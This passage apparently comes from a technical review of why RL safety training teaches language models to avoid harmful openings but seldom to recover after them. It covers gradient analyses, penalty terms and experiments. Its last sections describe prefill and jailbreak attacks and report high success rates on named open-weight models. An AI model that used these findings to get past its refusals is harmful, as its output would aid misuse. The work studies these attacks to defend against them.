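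GRPO's division by the standard deviation and DAPO's filtering both give more weight to rare failures, but neither changes this result in the two-step model. Let q be the share of safe answers that began harmfully, which is ar/(1 − a + ar). In any mixed group, the expected push against harmful openings is proportional to 1 − q, and the expected push toward recovery is proportional to r + (1 − r)q. The ratio of the second to the first is again r/(1 − a), however many of the sixteen responses failed. With small enough steps, training therefore follows the same path, though it may move along it faster.

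### How well the two-step model fits

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same a and r, that training takes small steps along the exact gradient, and that opening and recovering are single choices, although in practice each takes many tokens. It also assumes that a reward at the end trains the tokens after the opening. This may not hold beyond the harm horizon, the position after which the harmfulness of the finished response is settled.

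The most important assumption is that u and v are separate, but a real language model uses the same weights at every position. If training makes it better at recognizing a harmful request, it may become more likely to refuse at the first word and also more likely to stop after a harmful opening, even without practice at recovering.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that learning to refuse sometimes also improves recovery. Qwen3-8B started with a recovery rate of 7.5%, and the table predicts a final rate of 10% or 16%, but the measured rate was 56.6%. For the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, the two-step model predicts a recovery rate of 35% if it uses the DeepSeek model's starting rates and stops at the level of safety that model reached on StrongREJECT. The measured rate was 31.3%. These comparisons are rough because the researchers trained on direct requests but measured recovery on prefilled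 reasoning from adversarial prompts. Even so, the Qwen3-8B result is hard to explain unless learning to refuse also improved recovery.

The two-step model errs in the other direction on Peng and colleagues' results. They used DAPO to train a Llama-based DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on StrongREJECT with and without 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning prefilled. The share of safe answers rose from 57.8% to 96.8% without prefilling, and from 45.1% to 79.2% with it. At the same overall level of safety, the two-step model predicts about 93% with prefilling, so recovery lagged further behind avoidance than it predicts. Some of the prefilled reasoning may have been harmless, which would make the starting recovery rate look too high.

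Peng and colleagues also tested the model at intervals during training. The model trained with plain DAPO improved more slowly on the prefilled test than a version trained to recover from prefilled reasoning, and it leveled off lower. On ordinary adversarial prompts, plain DAPO was ahead at first, but then its progress slowed and the other version overtook it. The opposing view predicts this pattern, although slowing progress could have other causes.

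*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why training might not carry over from the start of a response to later positions. It assumes that a language model tends to continue text the way it began, so once the opening words are in place, the model is nearly certain of much of what follows. Nearly certain predictions have very small gradients. The paper shows that, under this assumption, the first update from the base model mainly changes the early tokens, whatever the training objective. Qi and colleagues also found that chat models differ from their base models mainly in the early tokens. The 2026 result covers only the start of training, so it doesn't rule out later changes at deeper positions.

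A model can also earn the full reward without learning much about harm. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a simple safe-or-harmful reward favors easy cues, such as the word "exploit" in a request. If refusing at such words earns the reward, the gradient fades before the model has learned to judge what the user wants. A model trained this way would have learned little it could use after a harmful opening. The paper bases this argument on an intuition and an analysis of a simplified model, and it does not measure recovery.

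### Why a KL penalty does not protect recovery

It might seem that a KL penalty would at least preserve whatever ability to recover the reference model has. But the usual penalty is an average over text that the trained model writes:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = average over responses from π_θ of log(π_θ/π_ref)

A state that the model never visits adds nothing to this average. In the two-step model, with a₀ and r₀ as the reference model's probabilities, the penalty splits into two parts:

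KL = KL(a ‖ a₀) + a · KL(r ‖ r₀)

The second part, which covers recovery, is weighted by a. Suppose the reference model recovers half the time, and a side effect of training lowers the trained model's rate to 5%. The divergence in the second step is then 0.49. If the model opens harmfully once in a thousand responses, this adds only 0.0005 to the penalty, and the change doesn't appear in the sampled text of most batches. DAPO drops the KL penalty, so it lacks even this weak protection.

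Reversing the order of the two models in the KL penalty gives the forward KL, which averages over text from the reference model. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that an unbiased estimate of its gradient requires samples from the reference model. If that model often opens harmfully, the samples include many such openings, and the forward KL heavily penalizes a loss of recovery. However, it also penalizes the trained model for avoiding openings that the reference model often writes. And if the reference model rarely recovers, both penalties pull the trained model toward that low recovery rate.

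### A parallel in mathematics

Self-correction in mathematics is a useful comparison because a checker can score both the first attempt and the revision. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a problem, then told it there might be an error and asked it to revise its solution. Before training, the first attempt was right 52.6% of the time and the second only 41.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

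Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. They point out that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its first attempt or by learning to make a better first attempt and repeat it.

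This supports the view that a model may learn to avoid mistakes instead of correcting them, but it doesn't show that a lack of mistakes was the cause. Even in the best runs, about 40% of first attempts were wrong, so the model had plenty of errors to practice on. A safety-trained model that rarely opens harmfully would have far fewer.

Kumar and colleagues' solution has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for its second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore still makes its usual mistakes and can earn more only by correcting them. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a mistake and negative when it replaces a right answer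 with a wrong one.

With both stages, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Without the first stage, accuracy improved by 2.2 percentage points between attempts instead of 4.4. A model trained only on first attempts, which is closest to plain reinforcement learning for safety, had the highest first-attempt accuracy of the three at 61.8%, but its accuracy fell to 59.4% when it revised its answers.

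Applied directly to safety, the first stage would keep the model writing harmful openings while it learned to recover. A developer can give the model the same practice by starting rollouts from supplied harmful openings. The method may also need a model that can already correct some mistakes. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the reward fell to zero when the first stage was tried on small models, and suggests that the models' limited ability to correct themselves may have been the cause.

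### What on-policy training can reinforce

The most general opposing argument is that reinforcement learning changes how often a model does things it can already do, but does not teach it new ones. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) apply this to safety in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, where they argue that safety training makes existing refusal patterns more likely and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. If they are right, reinforcement learning can make recovery common only in a model that already recovers sometimes. The same is true of the two-step model, because its gradient for recovery has a factor of r and is therefore zero when r is zero.

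Shida and colleagues take the general claim from research on reasoning. In their own experiment, they attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and combining several techniques raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. This shows that the model's refusals don't extend to some unfamiliar prompts, but the experiment didn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training only redistributed existing behavior.

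Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied the reverse situation, in which the reward sometimes favors harmful behavior. They trained eleven chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO with five rollouts per prompt. In one environment, the model acted as a life coach, while another language model played the user and scored how satisfied that user would be. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, so giving it could earn a high reward.

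In this environment, the larger chat models learned much less harmful behavior than the smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues then trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, which lacked the chat models' safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, although chat models of their size showed little or no harmful behavior. The researchers conclude that safety training acts as a buffer by making harmful responses so unlikely that on-policy training seldom samples them and so seldom reinforces them.

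If safety training makes harmful openings rare, on-policy training will seldom sample recoveries from them and so will seldom reinforce recovery, however high its reward.

The experiments don't show that rare behavior always stays rare. Three Qwen models began training with no measurable difference in harmful behavior between users who wanted encouragement and those who did not, but in the 4-billion-parameter model the difference rose sharply during the second half of training. In two other environments, larger models learned more harmful behavior than smaller ones. The life-coach environment also rewarded some safe responses, such as asking the user questions, so the larger models could score well without giving harmful advice. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so they did not test their suggestion that off-policy training would bypass the buffer.

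Research on reasoning gives more direct evidence that the starting behavior matters. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models with about 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle called Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its work and go back when it found an error, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked these habits. When the researchers first trained Llama on text that contained the habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) likewise reports that GRPO helped models find new strategies if they already backtracked, while the results for other models were limited or mixed.

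*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) provides evidence against this case. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO alone and gives three samples in which the trained model backtracks or corrects itself. These samples suggest that reinforcement learning can bring out self-correction without supervised examples, but they can't show how common the behavior became or how often the model did this before training.

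A rewarded behavior is harder to learn when the model is less likely to find it by chance. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, in which a model is rewarded only if it makes H two-way choices correctly in a row. A model that starts by guessing succeeds with probability 2^(−H), about one in a million for twenty choices. Starting some rollouts partway along a correct answer avoids the need for exponentially many attempts. Recovery is much easier to find, because nearly any sentence that breaks off and declines is enough, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested already produced such sentences some of the time. The main difficulty for these models is reaching enough harmful openings before the openings disappear.

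## Whether a final reward reaches the tokens after a harmful opening

In reinforcement learning for safety, a response usually earns one reward, after its last token. When a model opens harmfully during training, that reward has to train every position, and only changes after the opening can teach recovery. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that later positions get no useful signal, because the earlier tokens have already determined whether the response is harmful. If this is right, sampling more harmful openings would not help much, since the reward would still train only the opening. The argument is purely mathematical, and it is stronger for some kinds of opening than for others.

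### Expected harm after each token

Fix a prompt, and let Harm(y) measure how harmful a finished response y is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. After the first t tokens, the expected harm is

h_t = the average of Harm(y) over all the ways the model might finish the response

The expected harm of a response, given its first t tokens, is h_t. So h₀ is the average harm of the model's responses to the prompt, and h_T is the harm of the finished response. Token t changes the expected harm by h_t − h_{t−1}. This change averages zero because h_{t−1} is already the average of h_t over the possible next tokens, which makes the sequence a martingale.

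Young defines the harm information of a position as the variance of the change there:

I_t = average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

The changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total:

I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T = variance of Harm(y)

Suppose a model writing a two-token response has a 50% chance of opening harmfully and, if it does, a 5% chance of recovering with the second token.

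| What the model writes | Probability | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal from the first token | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| A harmful opening, then a recovery | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A harmful opening, then more harm | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 1 |

The first token moves the expected harm up or down by 0.475, so I₁ is 0.475², or about 0.226. After a refusal, the second token changes nothing. After a harmful opening, it moves the expected harm from 0.95 to 0 with probability 0.05 and to 1 with probability 0.95, a variance of 0.0475. Half of the responses open harmfully, so I₂ is half of that, about 0.024. Before rounding, I₁ and I₂ add up to 0.2494, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.475. The opening accounts for about 90% of the harm information.

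### The gradient as a covariance

The standard policy gradient multiplies the harm of the finished response by the gradient of each token's log-probability. At position t, everything after the token averages out to h_t, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the possible next tokens. What remains is

gradient at position t = average over y_<t of Cov(h_t, ∇log P(y_t | y_<t))

where y_<t is the text the model has written before position t. Training changes a next-token prediction only if some of the possible tokens lead to more expected harm than others. In the example, the gradients have size 0.2375 for the opening's logit and 0.02375 for the recovery's, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the two-step model of avoidance and recovery.

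Suppose the first k tokens fully determine the harm. Then h_t equals h_k at every later position, whatever the model writes. A constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the gradient from the reward is zero at every position after k, which is Young's harm horizon theorem.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but in an idealized policy gradient, the updates to tokens after harm is settled cancel on average and add only noise. Suppose that harm is already settled, that the next word is "first" with probability 0.8 or "next" with probability 0.2, and that every continuation gets an advantage of −1. When the model samples "first", the update lowers that word's logit by 0.2. When it samples "next", the update raises the logit of "first" by 0.8. The average change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

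The horizon is clearer in a longer response. Suppose the chance of a harmful opening is still 50%, but the model has a 1% chance of breaking off at each of the next ten tokens. After those ten tokens, the harm is settled. The opening has a harm information of 0.204, each of the next ten tokens has between 0.0041 and 0.0045, and every later token has none. The signal for recovery is weak at any one position, but it stays nearly level while the model can still turn back and then drops to zero.

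Young proves that the size of the gradient at positions before the horizon is bounded by a quantity proportional to the square root of the harm information. This bound resembles Razin and colleagues' bound involving the variance of the reward, but it applies to each position separately.

Young then adds a KL penalty and considers the model that minimizes

λ · (average harm) + (KL divergence from the base model, summed over positions)

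Here λ is the inverse of the coefficient β that usually multiplies the KL penalty. When λ is small, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ²I_t, which would explain why Qi and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens. The match is only approximate, because Young's formula averages over text that the trained model writes, while Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers that they supplied. In the two-token example, the predicted divergence is 9.5 times as large at the first token as at the second when averaged over the model's own text, but 4.75 times as large when the harmful opening is supplied.

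### Two ways for harm to be settled

An opening can do all the harm by itself, for example by giving a complete set of working instructions. The theorem then applies exactly, but the missing gradient on later tokens matters little because those tokens can no longer prevent the harm.

Harm can also look settled because the model hardly ever recovers, even though a safe ending is still possible. This happens after "Sure, here's a detailed guide", and the theorem doesn't strictly apply there. Young notes elsewhere in the paper that a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so there is always some chance of recovery and therefore some variance in the harm.

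That variance can be large, though it can't exceed 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat recovered 43% of the time after forty harmful tokens, which gives a variance of 0.245, so the outcome was still far from settled. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without safety training recovered only 6.6% of the time after 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning, which still gives a variance of 0.062. If training had sampled such openings, the final reward would have carried information about what came after them.

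Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization. That is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, and one of the paper's own formulas counts against it. For positions before the horizon, the model that minimizes the standard objective gives each token a probability proportional to

P_base(token) · e^(−λh_t)

After the harmful opening in the two-token example, h₂ is 0 if the model recovers and 1 if it doesn't. The standard objective therefore multiplies the odds of recovery by e^λ. With λ = 3, the recovery rate rises from 5% to 51%. With β = 0.1, λ is 10 and the rate would be 99.9%. The result does not depend on how often the model writes the opening, because the harm and the KL penalty in that state carry the same weight.

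So the objective favors recovery wherever recovery can still prevent harm, and the difficulty is learning to recover from a limited number of samples. Young acknowledges that the formulas describe the result of training to completion, not the path training takes. In the example, once the chance of a harmful opening falls from 50% to 0.1%, the harm information at the second token falls from 0.024 to 0.00005. But among the responses that open harmfully, the variance stays at 0.0475. After a harmful opening, the reward is as informative about recovery as before, but the model produces such openings 500 times less often.

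### Prompts, reward models and shared weights

Young analyzes one prompt at a time and gives no rule for combining different prompts' differing harm horizons into a single measure of how deeply a model is aligned. A model might recover well on the prompts it trained on and poorly on new ones.

The analysis also assumes that harm is known, whereas in practice a reward model estimates it. A reward model that scored responses mainly by their opening sentence would itself create a short horizon, even if a later refusal made the response safe. Developers can influence this by choosing how to score a response that starts to comply and then stops. If it scores the same as full compliance, training on that reward can't teach recovery from any position.

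The more serious limit is that Young's main results, like the two-step model, ignore the fact that positions share weights. In an appendix that accounts for this sharing, Young shows that updates driven by the early tokens also change predictions beyond the harm horizon, but argues that these changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm.

Young therefore predicts that, beyond the horizon, an aligned model's next-token predictions should differ from the base model's, but the aligned model should be no more likely to recover. Testing this would require measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of recovery at several positions. Regardless of this test, Young recommends that safety evaluations measure the probability of recovery.

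The prediction doesn't follow from the proof. Beyond the horizon, expected harm is constant, so it is uncorrelated with any change in the model's predictions, even one that raises the chance of a refusal from 5% to 50%. The proof shows only that the reward doesn't favor such a change at those positions. Training at other positions could still cause it as a side effect, because the weights are shared. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, recovery rates rose after plain reinforcement learning, although the openings they used did not fully determine the harm.

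### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes adding a term that trains recovery directly. The developer chooses Q, a distribution of harmful openings, and R, a set of tokens that begin a recovery. The full objective to minimize is

λ · (average harm) + μ · Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (average over openings from Q of 1 − P(R | opening)) + Σ_t KL_t

The new middle term penalizes the model for any probability it puts on tokens outside R after a supplied opening. The constant μ sets the penalty's strength, γ is at most 1 and can weaken the penalty at later positions, and KL_t is the divergence from the base model at position t. Because Q doesn't depend on what the model writes, training continues to include these openings as the model improves.

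Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has a simple form. If the base model begins a recovery with probability p₀ after some opening, the optimal probability p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + μγ^(t−1)

The log-odds of recovery rise by a fixed amount, whatever the starting point.

| Recovery probability in the base model | After a shift of 3 | After a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|
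| 0.1% | 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% |
| 5% | 51% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Young says that a base probability of 1% gains much more in absolute terms than one of 50%. This is true only for shifts above about 4.6. A shift of 3 adds 16 percentage points to a probability of 1% and 45 to a probability of 50%.

The penalty has to be much stronger when the base model almost never recovers. Raising the probability of recovery from one in a million to a half takes a log-odds shift of about 13.8. It also moves the model further from the base model. The KL divergence at that position is about 6.2, compared with 0.33 for a rise from 1% to 17%. Young expects that the model may lose some fluency or knowledge as a result of the larger divergence, and adds that stopping partway through a response may sometimes be worse than finishing it with some context.

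If γ is below 1, recovery is guaranteed only up to a certain depth. For example, if the base model begins a recovery at least 5% of the time, μ is 10 and γ is 0.99, the optimal model recovers at least half the time up to token 122. Doubling μ to 20 extends this by only 69 tokens. If γ is 1, a μ of 2.95 is enough for the optimal model to recover at least half the time at every position, provided that the base model's recovery rate never falls below 5%.

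The fixed shift also assumes that the penalty and the KL term give each opening the same weight. In the objective as written, however, the KL term is an average over the model's own text. Young explains in a remark that the shift must be multiplied by the opening's probability under Q, divided by its probability under the model. If Q supplies an opening 10% of the time and the model writes it 0.1% of the time, a shift of 3 becomes 300. In theory this makes recovery nearly certain. It also means that the KL term barely restrains how training changes the model's behavior after that opening.

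These results again describe the end of training. While recovery is rare, the penalty also has a weak gradient. If r is the probability of recovery and v is its logit, the derivative of 1 − r with respect to v has size r(1 − r), which is 0.0099 when r is 1%. Supervised fine-tuning instead minimizes −ln r, whose derivative has size 1 − r, or 0.99. Starting from a supplied opening ensures that training reaches the state that follows it, but at a recovery rate of 1%, a written example of recovery gives a gradient a hundred times larger than a penalty on the probability of failure does. Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for training on such examples, which is what Qi and colleagues did. Both methods favor recovery, but a model can learn it at very different speeds under each.

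### Predictable text and small gradients

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes shallow alignment to the small gradients of predictable text. It assumes that after some position, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, in both refusals and harmful answers. The gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the token scores respond to changes in the weights. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

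Real text is less predictable than this. On a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests, the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then leveled off. The paper notes that exact-token probabilities around 0.5 are high for ordinary prose, where the same meaning can be worded in many ways, and calls the result a soft version of its assumption. But at a probability of 0.5 the bound is C, seven times its value at 0.99, so it no longer guarantees a small gradient.

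This bound holds for any training objective. The next steps show that the late tokens contribute little to the loss gradient and that this continues over many updates, but the paper proves them only for SFT and DPO on a fixed set of responses. On-policy reinforcement learning may also sample responses that recover. Such a response is unpredictable at the point where it shifts from harmful to safe, and an improbable token that earns a high reward produces a large update.

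Young's covariance allows part of the argument to carry over. When nearly every response has the same next token, the expected harm can't vary much at that position. If one token has probability 1 − ε, with ε no more than a half, the variance of the expected harm is at most ε(1 − ε). At a probability of 0.99, the limit is 0.0099. So where a model is almost certain how to continue a harmful answer, there is little harm information and the average gradient from the reward is small. At a probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.25, which doesn't restrict the variance.

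The two explanations differ over why later tokens are hard to train. Young attributes the difficulty to later tokens no longer affecting the harm, while the analysis of autoregressive consistency attributes it to the model already assigning those tokens high probability. A refusal that follows a harmful opening has low probability, so the second explanation implies that supervised training on such refusals should work well even at late positions.

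In the same study, researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained one version on refusals given directly after the request and another on refusals that followed the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They trained a third to resume refusing after a harmful span inserted partway through a refusal. For each of the third version's training examples, they tried 32 positions for the span and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives the share of harmful outputs when they prefilled a harmful opening and when they prefilled part of a refusal followed by a harmful span.

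| Training data | Opening of 25 tokens | Opening of 100 tokens | Inserted span of 25 tokens | Inserted span of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals directly after the request | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after an inserted harmful span | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training after a harmful opening removed most of the weakness, so a model can learn to recover at later positions when the training examples include recovery. This recovery generalized only partly to longer openings and to harmful text in the middle of a refusal. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it.

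When a model writes by itself, it nearly always finishes a long refusal it has begun, so in its own samples the refusal appears to determine that the output will be harmless. Yet the untrained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it both gave harmful outputs more than 75% of the time after an inserted harmful span interrupted the refusal. The harm horizon therefore depends on whether the model generates all the tokens itself, and the reward reflects only the tokens it generates.

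### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, give another reason for weak training at later positions, arguing that the learning signal decays along the response. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. They add that late tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient.

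They derive this claim from the log-likelihood loss used in supervised training, then extend it to reinforcement learning and DPO. But in reinforcement learning the reward determines the size and direction of each token's update, so the supervised loss isn't enough to establish the claim. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for transformers, the usual architecture for language models. Transformers apply the same weights at early and late positions, and attention connects a late token directly to every earlier one, so it isn't clear why the gradient's path should be longer.

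Bach and colleagues mostly present evidence about the finished models. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between an aligned Llama 3.1 model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 by the twentieth. They also counted "base-favored tokens", which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. After harmful openings, they found about 45 of these at the earliest positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation and formatting.

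Each model's probabilities sum to one, so training that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others. Base-favored tokens therefore appear wherever training has changed the predictions, and their presence alone doesn't show the unfinished learning that Bach and colleagues infer from them. The count also comes from comparing the Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

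Their intervention is more informative. While the chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. With four harmful tokens prefilled, the share of harmful outputs fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The correction adds no new information about safety, because it only exaggerates differences that training had already made between the two models. The chat model must therefore already have favored refusal more than its base model did after the harmful opening, though often not enough to refuse.

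This is some evidence against the view that standard training has no useful effect on the tokens after the opening. It doesn't directly test Young's prediction, because four tokens are unlikely to determine whether a response is harmful, and the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the difference.

Bach and colleagues then trained the correction into the model's weights, using 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. The target predictions came from a teacher that exaggerated the difference between the chat model and its base model. An extra penalty lowered the probabilities of the 100 tokens most favored by the base model at each position. They tested the trained model by prefilling complete harmful openings from another benchmark.

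| Model | Harmful outputs before | Harmful outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Before this training, Qwen-3-8B reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of its 384 responses, but 136 of those were still harmful, usually because the reasoning came after the harmful content. Afterwards it did so in 231 responses, of which 196 were safe. An ordinary final reward would have scored nearly all of the earlier responses as failures, including those where the model had noticed the problem. The token-level penalty could change what the model wrote next even before the model had produced a complete recovery.

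## Whether a model that rarely opens harmfully needs to know how to recover

Plain reinforcement learning can teach recovery only through harmful openings that the model writes during training, and a well-aligned model writes very few. On one view, this is not a defect, because such a model almost never needs to recover in ordinary use, so practice would add little to its safety there. The main objection is that a model sometimes has to continue harmful openings it didn't write.

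### What DAgger's guarantee covers

DAgger's guarantee bounds the learner's total loss in terms of its error rate on the states it reaches itself. A kart driver that never leaves the middle of the track can have a low error rate even if it would drive off the track when placed at the edge. Similarly, suppose a model opens harmfully in one response out of a thousand and then always completes the harmful answer. If all its responses are equally long, its error rate over the tokens it writes is at most 0.1%. Either perfect recovery or never opening harmfully would prevent that one harmful answer in a thousand.

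A model that learns to break off harmful responses will sometimes break off harmless ones too. Suppose that 1% of a million requests are harmful and that the model opens harmfully on one in a thousand of those, or ten in total. If it also wrongly interrupts one in 10,000 of its answers to the other 990,000 requests, 99 people lose a good answer. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that recovery training also improves behavior without prefilling, as Peng and colleagues' results suggest.

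The guarantee says little about openings that someone else supplies. If harmful openings lead to a share a of the states the model visits, and its average error rate over all states is ε, then its error rate in those particular states can be as high as

ε / a

or 1 if that is smaller. With both a and ε at 0.001, the model could fail every time after a harmful opening. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% there would require an ε of 0.0001. If the model never writes harmful openings, a is zero and no value of ε guarantees anything about them.

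In one example from the two-step model of avoidance and recovery, a language model finished training with harmful openings in one of every thousand responses and recovered from 8% of them. It therefore gives a harmful answer 0.09% of the time when it writes the whole response, and 92% of the time when someone supplies a harmful opening. The analogy with DAgger therefore holds, and it explains why on-policy training can make a model safe in ordinary use without protecting it against prefilling.

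### How harmful openings arise

An adversarial prompt leads the model to write a harmful opening itself. The opening is on-policy for that prompt, so the model can sample it during plain reinforcement learning if the training set includes the prompt or a similar one. But covering enough kinds of attack is difficult. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 jailbreak techniques on eight models. One role-play technique succeeded every time against four of the models. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking was unexpectedly vulnerable to techniques that encode the text, which raised the attack success rate against it 4.4-fold. A model that rarely opens harmfully on its training prompts may still do so often under an unfamiliar attack.

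Unusual sampling settings can make rare openings more common. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature τ, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, and the token that begins a harmful opening has 0.1%, the harmful token's probability rises to 3.1% at temperature 2. Plain reinforcement learning seldom samples such openings at the usual settings. A developer could sample some rollouts at a higher temperature, but the rest of the text would also become more erratic.

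An attacker can get a similar effect by asking repeatedly. If 0.1% of responses open harmfully, 115 attempts have an 11% chance of producing at least one harmful opening. These openings are all on-policy, so a low rate protects the model against this attack only if the attacker makes few attempts.

Prefilling puts the model in a state it might never reach by itself. If the model gave each token of an opening a probability of 0.5, it would write a given 20-token opening about once in a million responses and a given 50-token opening about once in 10¹⁵. Plain reinforcement learning will almost never sample that exact opening, so recovery from it has to generalize from openings that training did sample. Attackers can also choose text that looks nothing like the model's own writing.

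Harmful openings can also build up over a long agent run, in which a model takes many steps, calling tools and reading the results. If the earlier steps have already gone some way toward a harmful result, taking the next step is much like continuing a response after a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning over complete runs, unlike training on single responses, can reach such states if the runs are long enough and the model takes every step itself.

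A model sometimes continues a response that another model began. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, part of the documentation for its programming interface (API), explains that when a refusal interrupts a response, the developer may send the partial text to a fallback model to continue. The partial text may be harmless, but it is off-policy for the fallback model, which might not have written it.

### Attack rates on open-weight models

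Two studies from 2026 measured how well prefilling works on recent models. Li and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 harmful prompts from five datasets. Another language model rewrote each request as the start of reasoning that goes along with it. The researchers placed this text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response to measure the effect of its position. A stronger version added encouragement before and after the text.

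Placing the text at the end of the prompt raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when the models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing it at the start of the response raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. For direct answers this was a 3.4-fold increase, which implies a rise from about 17% to 59%. The most extreme case was ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, where the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

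Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how safety training presents harmful text. Markers separate the user's prompt from the model's response, and models learn to refuse harmful text that comes before the response but seldom learn to question harmful text that appears to be their own.

The study also gives a short proof that prefilling is a stronger attack than putting the attacker's text at the end of the prompt. The proof assumes that the last few tokens receive nearly all of the model's attention. The text is among those tokens if it starts the response, but not if it ends the prompt, because the markers between the prompt and the response come after it. The conclusion follows directly from the assumption, but the assumption is too strong, since it also implies that the user's request has almost no influence on the answer.

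Reasoning helped some models recover. With the stronger text at the start of the reasoning, nine reasoning models produced unsafe content in 32.5% of their responses to SorryBench, one of the five datasets. Only 16.6% of their final answers were unsafe, so about half of the responses with unsafe content still ended in a safe answer. Some of the reasoning counted as unsafe may have been harmless, since Li and colleagues found that their automated judge sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed a harmful request before refusing it. On another dataset, none of the responses from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B were unsafe when it reasoned first, compared with 35.2% when it answered directly.

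In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI studied persistent attackers by testing 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made 115 attempts per request, using five versions of each of 23 prefilling strategies. They counted an attempt as successful only if two automated judges both rated the output as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without prefilling.

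The main results cover six large recent models. With all 115 prefilled attempts, the attacks succeeded on nearly every request for five of them and on 75% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best single strategy, with five attempts per request, succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four other models. Even without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once in 115 attempts on 83% of requests.

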